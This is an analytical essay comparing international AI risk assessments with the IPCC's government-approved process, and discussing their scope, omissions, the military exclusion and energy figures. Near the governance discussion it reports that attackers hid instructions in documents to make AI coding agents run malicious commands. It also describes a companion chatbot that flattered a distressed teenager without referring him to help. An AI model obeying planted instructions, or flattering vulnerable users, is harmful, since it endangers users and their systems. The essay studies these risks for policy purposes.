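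None of these mistakes overturns a main finding, and the members called the text preliminary. But errors in the summary matter more because, at its launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the summary in all six official UN languages and the full report only in English and French. A Spanish- or Arabic-speaking official would have needed to read English or French to check the jobs figure in the full report.

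Broad authorship can also make the findings look better supported than they are. The members cite the 2026 Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma and the lack of independent safety testing. Governments shouldn't count agreement between the two assessments on these points as two separate confirmations, particularly as Bengio leads one series and co-chairs the other.

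### From Geneva to the 2027 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced on 1 July that it would present its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week, and that over 30 members would attend. The Dialogue has no procedure for governments to accept or reject the report. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, only had to summarise the discussion, so governments could welcome the science without committing to any of the findings.

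UN leaders tried to use the findings to press governments to act. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but the Secretary-General is free to draw his own conclusions from its work.

China's universities responded warmly to the Panel's report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), published the day the Dialogue opened, praises the Panel for treating the global South as a participant in governance and not just a recipient of technology. It also highlights the Panel's attention to open models from Chinese developers, and asks for more on shared computing power, independent testing and incident reporting. The commentary is evidence of the report's appeal to those who want a larger role for the UN, but it is not a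 statement by the Chinese government.

Governments showed some interest in stronger rules in September. On the sidelines of the General Assembly, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The leaders of Finland and Norway had promoted it. The Panel released its first thematic brief on the same day, so the declaration is not evidence that the brief persuaded anyone.

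In July the Panel planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, with others possible on subjects such as courts and financial markets. It then made the Hugging Face break-in the subject of its first brief. The briefs are flexible, but Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel has also said that it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to take on new tasks from member states, which gives governments some influence over its agenda.

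Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, had expected the first annual report in July 2026. The preliminary text gave the members almost another year to finish the comprehensive report, which they will present at the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

Under the resolution, the co-chairs of that Dialogue will then consult governments on their common priorities. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the UN General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue in their present form. Governments could therefore change or end the Panel's mandate after seeing only one full report, and before the current members' terms end in February 2029.

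## The case for government-approved findings on the climate model

Governments did not have to approve any of the wording in the Safety Report or the UN Panel's preliminary report, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of some scientists. Findings on climate change are harder to dismiss this way because 195 governments approve, line by line, the summary of each report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988.

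The main argument for an AI body of this kind is that a government cannot easily disown a finding it has approved. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that governments are not supposed to reopen an approved summary in negotiations under the UN's climate convention. He cites researchers who credit the summary with a "perceived binding force". An approved finding on AI could have a similar effect. If governments had agreed, for example, that developers' own tests often miss dangerous abilities, a delegate would find it hard to argue a year later that those tests were enough.

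Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, also see value in the negotiation itself. The officials who take part later work on domestic policy and in other international talks, and they bring the knowledge and contacts they gained.

Approval mainly makes it awkward to dispute the science during a negotiation, but it does not oblige a government to act. The United States approved the IPCC's summary in March 2023 and has since left the Paris climate agreement.

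### How the IPCC arrives at an approved text

An IPCC report begins with scoping, under procedures set out in an appendix to the panel's governing principles (IPCC, 2013). Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau, a committee that governments elect, nominate experts for a meeting to draft the report's outline. Governments then decide in plenary whether to commission the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget, so they can keep a subject out before anyone has written about it.

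Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors for the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. The bureau of each working group chooses from these lists or adds experts whose publications it knows. It should balance scientific views, regions and gender, and mix newcomers with experienced authors. According to a briefing from Climate Access, the physical science volume of 2013 had 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, as well as more than 600 contributing authors.

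The lead authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, with each government sending one combined set of comments. Review editors, who have written none of the material they oversee, help keep each chapter balanced and complete. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can check how the authors answered a government's requests.

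Governments examine the summary for policymakers more closely than the main report. The working group's co-chairs draft it alongside the main report, and governments comment on the final draft in writing. Delegates and authors then meet to go through it line by line. In 2013 the session on the physical science volume lasted four days. In its fact sheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?*, the IPCC (2024) argues that this discussion makes the statements clearer and more direct, and that the authors' presence keeps every change consistent with the full report. Bommasani adds that the scientists can veto changes that do not reflect the scientific consensus.

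Governments "accept" the full report without discussing it line by line. Acceptance means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced, while the lead authors stay responsible for its content. The synthesis report, which draws on the volumes of all three working groups, has a main text of 30 to 50 pages and a summary of five to ten pages. Governments approve the summary line by line and "adopt" the main text section by section, and the IPCC allows five to seven working days for both.

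No single government has a formal veto. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires governments to do all they can to reach consensus, but if they fail, those who still object can have their views explained and recorded. In practice, a delegation has more leverage than the rules give it, because it can hold up a meeting that has a deadline.

The authors have their own duty to report disagreement. They express uncertainty in standard terms for confidence and likelihood, and they must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. In slides on the website of ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, IPCC chair Jim Skea quotes a further rule that lead authors must record scientifically valid views even when they cannot reconcile them with the consensus.

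The table compares this procedure with those of the two AI series.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Working group bureaux choose the authors, using lists from governments and observer organisations | The Chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members whom the Secretary-General recommends |
| Who writes | Large author teams, with over 200 lead authors for one volume in 2013 | A little over 30 writers for the 2026 edition | The 40 members, with some drafting help |
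| Who approves | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | The Chair | The members themselves |
| Cycle length | Five to seven years | About one year, with Key Updates in between | One year, with thematic briefs when needed |
| Treatment of dissent | Chapters describe differing scientific views, and governments can have objections recorded | Nominees can have objections noted in a footnote or an appendix | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |

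Pouget and colleagues describe an episode from 2024 that illustrates the difference government approval makes. Ireland's nominee thought the tone of the interim Safety Report was "excessively negative", and the report carried a short note of this dissent. An Irish delegate at an IPCC session could have pressed for milder wording in the summary. If the other governments and the authors had agreed, every reader would have read the milder version.

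### Three proposals for building consensus on AI

The idea of an IPCC for AI is older than either series. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before the Bletchley summit, described an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI" that would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that governments might have to act on some dangers before any harm occurred, and that they could not prepare together without a shared account of where the technology was heading.

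Ho and colleagues were less confident that it would work. They suggested that if legitimacy was the main aim, states' representatives should be heavily involved and the Commission might copy line-by-line approval. But they also wanted a clear buffer between the scientists and policymakers pursuing national interests. Climate science provides that buffer because it is a large, mature discipline that politicians cannot easily influence, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was too thin to do so. They concluded that a body with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels might better suit the pace of AI. The Safety Report, which Bengio began to lead soon afterwards, looks more like those panels than like the Commission.

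Pouget, Dennis and colleagues developed their proposal from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They thought that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted, so they proposed two. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would produce broad reports over several years. A separate body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and independent academics would control its text. The UN could formally request this report as an input to its own. They wanted the two processes to be separate enough that a dispute in the UN could not delay the academics' report.

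Three possible hosts for the independent report were compared. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical staff but few member countries. The OECD had a long record of expert reports, but many countries saw it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had wider membership but less secure funding.

Governments built something different from this plan. The independent report continues, but still with a British secretariat. For the UN, governments chose the option that Pouget and colleagues had warned against, a panel led by scientists under UN auspices. They feared that such a panel would dilute the content on AI risks and still miss the political benefits of involving member states. The second concern has held up better than the first. Governments have no part in writing the UN Panel's text, but the Panel did make loss of control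 the subject of its first thematic brief.

Bommasani, who helped write the 2025 Safety Report, would give the task to researchers. He separates three activities: scientists generate evidence, reports such as Bengio's synthesise it, and experts then have to work out what they agree on. He sees no established process for the third, and he wants one from NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests starting with low-cost trials: a standing working group, a track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with participant surveys before and after.

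His examples are narrow enough to be plausible. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" evaluations, but experts have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. They also disagree on whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. On such questions, researchers could at least say which measures are valid and what they cost.

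Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's remit, and others that the field is too divided. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's work brought them closer. He also admits that the conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and he would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers. That may not satisfy a government that already suspects American companies of setting the agenda. The proposal also would not commit any government to what the researchers agreed, and it is this commitment that gives IPCC summaries their political weight. The proposal would work better as a source of material for an assessment than as a replacement for one.

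### Where AI differs from the climate

AI changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable. A five-year assessment that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would finish in late 2027, and governments would have agreed on its outline when few people were using AI agents. The IPCC's two rounds of review normally take at least 16 weeks, which is longer than the UN Panel spent on its whole preliminary report.

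Defenders of the model can point out that scoping, writing and review take up most of the five to seven years, while delegates approve the summary in about a week. In principle, delegates could approve ten pages a year based on a report that independent scientists had already written. But line-by-line negotiation requires delegates who understand the subject, and the few countries with such experts would dominate the discussion. An annual round would also strain governments that struggle to find time for the IPCC's existing work. An IPCC (2026) document from March records that delegations could not agree on when to review the body's principles, or on whether a task group could work on this between sessions.

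The IPCC does have a faster product, the technical paper, which experts and governments review but governments do not approve. However, it may only use material already in the IPCC's reports, so under that rule an AI body could not have used one to assess the Hugging Face break-in. Updating only on a fixed calendar would also miss too much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the 22 experts at their workshop generally wanted changes in the evidence, such as a new kind of attack or a much more capable model, to trigger updates to risk estimates.

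Companies hold much of the best evidence on AI, including test results and data on how people use their products. IPCC authors may cite unpublished material, but reviewers must be able to see it on request. A company that would share its data with a few scientists might refuse to show it to hundreds of reviewers, some of whom work for foreign governments. Pouget and colleagues propose that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national AI safety institutes, collect such data and remove the sensitive parts before publication. The interim Safety Report had no way to use confidential data either, so the problem isn't unique to the climate model. Government involvement might even help, because governments can require companies to report.

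The lack of a long data record is harder to overcome. Engineers can check a flood-risk model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the events have not happened and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by running trials to see how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but such trials do not validate the whole model. An AI assessment would also have less research to draw on than a climate assessment. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, using 14,000 papers. They suggest that an AI body could hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage the missing work, though it would then be doing more than reviewing existing studies.

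### Pressure towards cautious estimates

When evidence is this thin, negotiators have more room to argue over wording. Jackson and colleagues report that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. They expect an AI body to face the same problem, with pressure from developers as well as governments. They give no figures to support these claims about the IPCC, but there is evidence that governments weaken its text. In March 2023, delegates spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relies on the only media outlet allowed in the room, reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States,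 China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message.

The United States and China would have similar interests in an assessment of AI because most notable models come from their institutions. Both would take part when delegates discussed how dangerous such models are.

Seeking consensus can lead to caution even without political pressure. Bommasani cites critics who say the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because people can agree on those, and so plays down extreme possibilities. He observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An approved summary might therefore be weakest on extreme risks, where governments most need advice.

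The IPCC argues that government approval is sound because the scientists are present and the chapters stay intact. This is partly right, since delegates cannot insert a claim that the chapters contradict, and the published review comments help readers trace earlier pressure. But delegates can leave out an inconvenient finding without contradicting anything, and many ministers read only the summary. The rules also allow authors to change an accepted chapter to match the summary, though they must list the changes in writing.

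Governments need not approve every finding. Some findings on AI change slowly, such as how few companies make advanced chips or how little independent safety testing there is. Governments could negotiate a text on these that wouldn't go out of date within months, and their agreement would be useful. Findings on what the newest models can do are better suited to independent scientists. Pouget and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour.

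### Smaller precedents

Ho and colleagues also mention a lighter model than the IPCC, the Scientific Assessment Panel, which studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, based on expert panels' findings. This task is smaller than the IPCC's because it concerns one environmental problem, and the cycle is shorter. The ozone panels also report to governments that have already agreed to limit the chemicals and can tighten the limits if the evidence changes. AI has no such treaty, and four years between assessments would still be too long. The precedent supports a narrow scope and a direct link to decisions more than any particular timetable.

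Pouget and colleagues discuss two other models. Governments approve the summaries of the UN-backed biodiversity panel, IPBES, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES authors may also use government reports and other work that has not been peer reviewed, as the Safety Report's writers do. This flexibility has made IPBES reports less consistent and less relevant to policy. Governments do not approve the reports of the UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, but they supply data and review drafts, and the General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would be enough for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

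The UN Panel is already closer to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC, because the General Assembly appoints its members and does not approve their text. If governments want to add a short approved summary, they could do so in the session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may review the Panel's mandate.

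## What the reports cover, what they omit, and the case for a wider view of risk

An assessment can inform readers only about the subjects its authors chose to cover, whether scientists or governments have the final say on it. Those choices differ considerably between the 2025 Safety Report, the 2026 edition and the UN Panel's preliminary report.

The table compares the reports on 15 subjects. For the two Safety Reports, "full" means that a subject has its own section, and the table gives the section's approximate length. "Brief" means that it appears in the executive summary or shares a section. The UN text is divided into broad domains, so there "full" means a box or a series of findings, and "brief" means a few sentences. Subjects marked "absent" may still come up in passing.

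| Subject | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Full, 7 pages | Full, 7 pages | Full |
| Biological misuse | Full, 9 pages | Full, 7 pages | Brief |
| Manipulation | Full, 5 pages | Full, 7 pages | Full |
| Reliability | Full, 4 pages | Full, 5 pages | Full |
| Loss of control | Full, 10 pages | Full, 8 pages | Brief |
| Jobs | Full, 9 pages | Full, 5 pages | Full |
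| Human autonomy | Absent | Full, 7 pages | Full |
| Bias | Full, 8 pages | Absent | Brief, but full on languages |
| Privacy | Full, 5 pages | Absent | Brief |
| Copyright | Full, 5 pages | Absent | Absent |
| Environment | Full, 11 pages | Absent | Brief |
| Market concentration | Full, 5 pages | Absent | Full |
| Children | Brief | Absent | Full |
| Benefits | Brief | Brief | Full |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent |

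Copyright has lost the most coverage since 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions it twice, once as an area where investors need clear law and once in a list of laws that may have to adapt. The 2026 Safety Report has no section on market concentration either, although India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" in his foreword among the subjects it reviews.

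Both editions of the Safety Report also leave out narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few similar ones. In the 2025 edition, Bengio acknowledged that such systems can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. The boundary is not always clear, and Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein predictor, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact. The UN Panel includes narrow systems, mostly as a source of benefits in medicine, farming and science.

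### Why the 2026 edition is narrower

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for concentrating on emerging risks. The evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, so careful analysis is most useful there. They also wanted to leave the broader social effects of AI to other assessments. They use "emerging" both for risks that already cause documented harm and for risks that are uncertain but could be severe.

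These reasons do not fully explain which harms were kept and which were dropped. In January 2025, Bengio listed the harms already well established: scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. If thin evidence had been the test for inclusion, all of these would have been candidates for removal. The 2026 edition keeps scams, fake images and reliability but drops bias and privacy. Privacy arguably had the stronger case for inclusion, because the evidence on it was incomplete. Researchers had found no sign of widespread violations, but organisations were starting to use general-purpose AI in healthcare and to monitor workers, which created new risks.

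The environment is also an odd omission from a report about the most capable AI models, since they take the most computing power to train.

Some of the dropped subjects affect those that remain. According to the 2025 edition, legal uncertainty about copyright had led AI companies to share less information about their training data, which made it harder for outsiders to do safety research. Market concentration affects reliability because if many banks or hospitals depend on the same few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition covers testing and faulty outputs in detail but doesn't discuss either connection.

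Judging by page counts, the narrower scope made the 2026 report shorter more than it made it deeper. Busy officials may well prefer a shorter report. The sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright took up about 29 pages in 2025. Of the subjects in the table that both editions treat in full, only manipulation and reliability have longer sections in 2026. The page layouts differ, so small changes mean little, but the section on jobs shrank from nine pages to five. The main addition was a new section on human autonomy.

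### The exclusion of military AI

Resolution 79/325 limits the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain. The Panel's largest omission is therefore military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also treats chemical and biological risks as outside its mandate to the extent that they concern the military domain.

The Panel can therefore assess whether AI could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but apparently not whether it could help a state's weapons programme do so. On non-state groups, the Panel writes that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents. It adds that scientists poorly understand how large this danger is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. This passage, from a list of evidence gaps, is most of what the Panel writes about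 a subject that the Safety Report covers in seven pages.

The limit is hard to apply to a technology that civilians and soldiers both use. A model that can help a state laboratory solve a technical problem may also help a private one, and evidence about one case is usually relevant to the other. The limit may also have affected the Panel's account of cyberattacks. In their executive summary, the members write that "criminals and bad actors" have used AI in attacks, whereas Bengio and colleagues also mention attackers associated with states. The members may instead have left states out from diplomatic caution or to save space.

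The Safety Report is not bound by the UN's rule and discusses biological weapons without separating state from non-state users. But Bengio warned in 2025 that this risk is hard to assess fully because much of the research is classified. He left autonomous weapons out of that edition, saying that other forums deal with them. Neither series gives governments an independent review of the evidence on military AI, though those forums may be the right place to negotiate limits on weapons.

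Excluding military uses of AI from the Panel's mandate probably made the Panel possible. Governments that guard their military programmes closely would have had more reason to oppose a body that could examine them, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. But the exclusion also means that the only assessment with authors appointed by the whole UN membership cannot address some of the gravest uses of AI.

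### The system safety critique

Dobbe (2025) raises a different objection, about how the Safety Report looks at the risks it does cover. His paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responded to the first full edition a week after it came out. He works at Delft University of Technology and draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades.

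In system safety, harm comes from machines, people and institutions acting together. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to sort incoming patients and the chatbot is sometimes wrong. Whether a patient is harmed depends on whether a nurse has time to check the answer, does so, and has the authority to overrule it, as well as on how the hospital trained its staff and what its managers reward. An engineer who tests only the chatbot can measure how often it is wrong but cannot tell whether the hospital is safe.

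Dobbe argues that the 2025 edition defines AI systems and their safety too narrowly. Its glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, but leaves out the people who use it. Safety means mainly that the system avoids harmful outputs. These definitions make it easy to focus on remedies in the model and its filters and overlook staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses.

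He then distinguishes safety from reliability. An accurate facial recognition system does exactly what its designers intended, but a government can use it to persecute a minority, so reliability does not guarantee safety. A system can also be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation can cope because newer measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Many of the techniques in the 2025 edition are meant to make a model's outputs more reliable. Dobbe thinks these techniques may succeed without addressing the main causes of harm.

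The 2025 edition describes malfunctions as harm that can occur even when users intend none. Dobbe also argues that developers can foresee many of these failures, even if users cannot, so responsibility belongs to the companies that build and deploy the systems. Calling the harm unintended may shift responsibility to someone who could not realistically have prevented it.

Finally, Dobbe is sceptical of the general-purpose design itself. Engineers who work with steel are limited by what it can bear, but software has no such physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patching problems with more software. Leveson, the engineer whose work he relies on, calls this the curse of flexibility. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI because the developers do not fully understand their own models and often have little contact with the places where people use them. Dobbe concludes that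 "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler systems, or none at all, would serve many safety-critical settings better.

A case in the report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows the value of this approach. A 14-year-old boy in the United States died by suicide after long exchanges with a companion chatbot. According to his mother's testimony to Congress, the chatbot did not suggest professional help or alert a guardian when he disclosed severe distress. The report describes the product as engagement-driven and links such cases to chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. A test of the model's answers might have caught part of the problem, but the problem also included the company's commercial aims, a minor's access to the product and the lack of any way to reach a person.

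But the approach has limits. Aviation has trained pilots, licences and rules, so engineers can design around an unreliable forecast, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for purposes that nobody planned. There is even less of a system to design when people run an open-weight model in private. For biological misuse, the information a model can provide and the tasks it can do are a large part of the danger. A review centred on models is therefore incomplete for some risks but necessary for others.

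Dobbe is also fairer to the Safety Report than his title suggests. He credits the 2025 edition with covering a broad list of risks and notes that it mentions system safety, although not in the executive summary. He complains that it does not explain how the risks were chosen or how complete the list is. The 2026 edition, which he informally reviewed, partly addresses this complaint by giving reasons for its scope. But it also drops several of the social and environmental effects that he wanted readers to see as connected to safety.

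### Present harms and uncertain ones

The dropped subjects raise the question of how an assessment should divide its space between present harm and possible future harm. The case for putting established harms first is that they already have victims, and governments know enough to act. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that at least 24% of adults in the United States use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies have documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions. A health ministry can respond to figures like these without a forecast of AI in 2030. The Panel adds that many of today's harms fall on people who are already disadvantaged, who are also less able to get a minister's attention.

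Critics who hold this view can also argue that the Safety Report gives too much space to uncertain risks. The sections on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control filled about 20% of the pages on risk in 2025 and nearly 30% in 2026. Their share rose because other sections were dropped, not because they grew. In 2025 Bengio called loss of control a set of "hypothetical future scenarios" and reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause them. An official could reasonably ask why the report kept its section on loss of control but dropped the one on discrimination, for which the evidence had become stronger.

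The recent history of AI-enabled hacking supports covering risks before they are well established. A government that had read only about established harms in early 2025 would have been poorly prepared for what followed. In January 2025, Bengio placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was only gradually emerging. By spring 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, new models had found many unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for them. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

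Uncertain risks also differ in how much time they leave governments to respond. A government that is slow to deal with biased hiring software can still correct it, though the people it turned away will already have been harmed. The same government may be unable to reverse an engineered pandemic. This difference justifies giving severe risks more space than the current evidence alone would, and the Hugging Face break-in makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distraction. But the difference does not justify removing bias and privacy altogether, so the critics' objection to that omission is stronger than their objection to the inclusion of severe risks.

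### How far the replies go

Bengio and colleagues settled the scope of the 2026 edition by July 2025, leaving these subjects to a UN Panel that governments had promised but not yet created. The General Assembly created the Panel a month later, and the edition came out before the Panel had any members. This weakens the argument that one assessment can omit subjects if another covers them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far taken over only part of the work. It covers children, languages, benefits and the concentration of the industry more fully than any edition of the Safety Report. It gives the environment one dense paragraph of findings and an entry in its list of evidence gaps. It gives privacy a few sentences, mostly about surveillance and the collection of personal data, and names neither privacy nor copyright among the subjects of its planned thematic briefs.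 Readers who want a full international review of privacy and copyright still have to use the 2025 Safety Report, whose evidence stops in early December 2024.

The 2026 edition does more to address the system safety critique. Its chapter on remedies, which was called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025, is now called "Risk management" and has an eight-page section on societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues start from the premise that safeguards will sometimes fail, so societies also need ways to absorb the damage and recover. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The new section on human autonomy covers users as well as models.

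These additions take the analysis beyond the model, but resilience is mostly about what happens after something has gone wrong. A hospital might have a good emergency plan, for example, and still have been unwise to buy a chatbot. System safety engineers aim to prevent accidents by designing everything around the AI system as well as the system itself, including who may use it and for what.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to Dobbe's position. In its chapter on governance, it states that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users. To support this, it reports that attackers got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. That weakness lies in how the agent connects to the outside world as well as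 in the model. The panel also warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the result, and that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that arise when many agents interact. Like Dobbe, it considers task-specific systems easier to govern in high-stakes settings.

The Panel's members do not yet follow their own rule. Their main evidence on what AI can do opens with a chart of models' best scores on three benchmarks, and much of what they report about cyber abilities comes from tests of models. This may be unavoidable for now, because realistic tests are expensive, few organisations have invested in them, and the Panel can ask for evidence on deployed systems but cannot produce it.

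### Evidence that an omission mattered

The most direct way to test the system safety critique is to examine records of real incidents. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, and the EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious ones. If investigators find that most harm came from poorly trained users, bad incentives or use in the wrong setting, then reviews centred on models have missed its main causes, but they have missed little if most harm came from abilities or behaviour that a test of the model could have revealed. Investigators would have to look for both kinds of cause, because a report that records only the model's output will always make the model seem to be the cause.

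Dropping a subject from the 2026 edition matters if that subject would change a conclusion the edition still draws. A failure at one AI provider that stopped work in several hospitals at once would show that reliability cannot be judged apart from market concentration. Copyright would matter if lawsuits led developers to withhold data that outside safety testers need. An omission could also affect policy, for example if governments that relied on the 2026 edition left bias and privacy out of their national plans. That effect would be harder to show, since many governments already have laws on both and take advice from elsewhere.

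The military exclusion would matter if a government asked the Panel about a danger with both civilian and military aspects, such as a civilian model that had helped a state develop a pathogen. The members would then have to leave out the evidence about the state's programme or argue that the resolution allowed them to use it. The General Assembly can settle this in advance by stating, when it reviews the mandate, whether the Panel may assess civilian AI systems that armed forces also use.

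## How the reports treat energy use

The Safety Report dropped its 11-page section on the environment in 2026, the longest section it cut that year. This harm should be easier to assess than loss of control or an engineered pandemic, because engineers can meter the electricity a data centre uses. But AI's share of that electricity is uncertain, and some of the published figures are inconsistent.

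### From the interim report to the UN Panel

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024) covers the environment in about a page. It estimates that data centres, servers and data networks account for 1–1.5% of the world's electricity demand, and that AI probably uses well under half of the electricity in data centres. The largest training runs of 2023 used an estimated 40 gigawatt-hours each, including cooling. If that figure tripled every year, a single run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours (90,000 gigawatt-hours), over half of what all US data centres used in 2022.

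This extrapolation is very sensitive to the growth rate. Tripling every year for seven years multiplies the starting figure by more than 2,000, but doubling every year multiplies it by only 128, which would give a run of about 5 TWh. The environment section of the 2025 edition does not repeat the extrapolation.

In that edition, Bengio called general-purpose AI a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to environmental harm. Data centres and transmission networks produced greenhouse gases equivalent to 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, just under 1% of the world's energy-related emissions. AI accounted for 10–28% of the energy used in data centres. He calculated from these figures that AI accounted for 0.1–0.28% of energy-related emissions.

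These global shares are small, but data centres are concentrated in a few places. They used over 20% of Ireland's electricity in 2023. The electricity that supplies US data centres also emits almost 50% more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the national average.

The evidence on water was weaker. In 2024 Bengio cited a forecast that AI could consume billions of cubic metres by 2027, and in 2025 he put the figure at trillions of litres, the same order of magnitude. He noted that researchers still disagreed about how to measure AI's water use. This is difficult partly because factories and data centres return much of the water they take. Intel's Ocotillo chip plant in Arizona withdrew 10.6 billion litres in 2023 but consumed only 1.9 billion, so the choice of measure changes the result more than fivefold. Cutting emissions can also increase water use, since nuclear power stations need more cooling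 water than gas-fired ones.

Bengio acknowledged that nobody had a precise total for the energy use or emissions of general-purpose AI, and that forecasts were even less reliable than current estimates. The 2026 edition kept energy only as a possible limit on AI progress, because developers may not be able to get enough power for larger models. It did not cover how AI's energy demand affects the climate or local power supplies.

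In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed growing energy and water use, emissions, demand for critical minerals, and electronic waste, and warned that these burdens fall disproportionately on the global South. It said there was still no standard way to measure and report these effects across AI's life cycle, and it gave no figure for electricity or water use. The panel also charted the capital spending of five large technology companies, which rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, but it did not convert this into power demand in the environmental passages.

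There is no sign yet of the thematic brief that the members plan on the environment.

### The International Energy Agency's figures

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that all data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of about 17%. It projects that they will use about 945 to 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure.

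These figures make some of the forecasts in the 2025 Safety Report look too high. The 2025 Safety Report cited a projection that data centres' demand would rise from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. By the IEA's count, demand would have to more than double between 2025 and 2026 to reach that level. Part of the difference is probably that the projection covers more than data centres. The same section of the report put data centres at 240–340 TWh in 2022 and cryptocurrency mining at another 100–150 TWh, so the 460 TWh figure fits only if it includes mining. Even so, adding a similar amount for mining to the IEA's 2025 figure would leave the total far below 1,000 TWh.

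Bengio also showed a range of forecasts for the United States alone, from 270 to 930 TWh in 2030. The top of that range is almost as much as the IEA expects for the whole world. He used the chart to show how uncertain the forecasts were, but a range this wide would be little help to a minister planning power stations.

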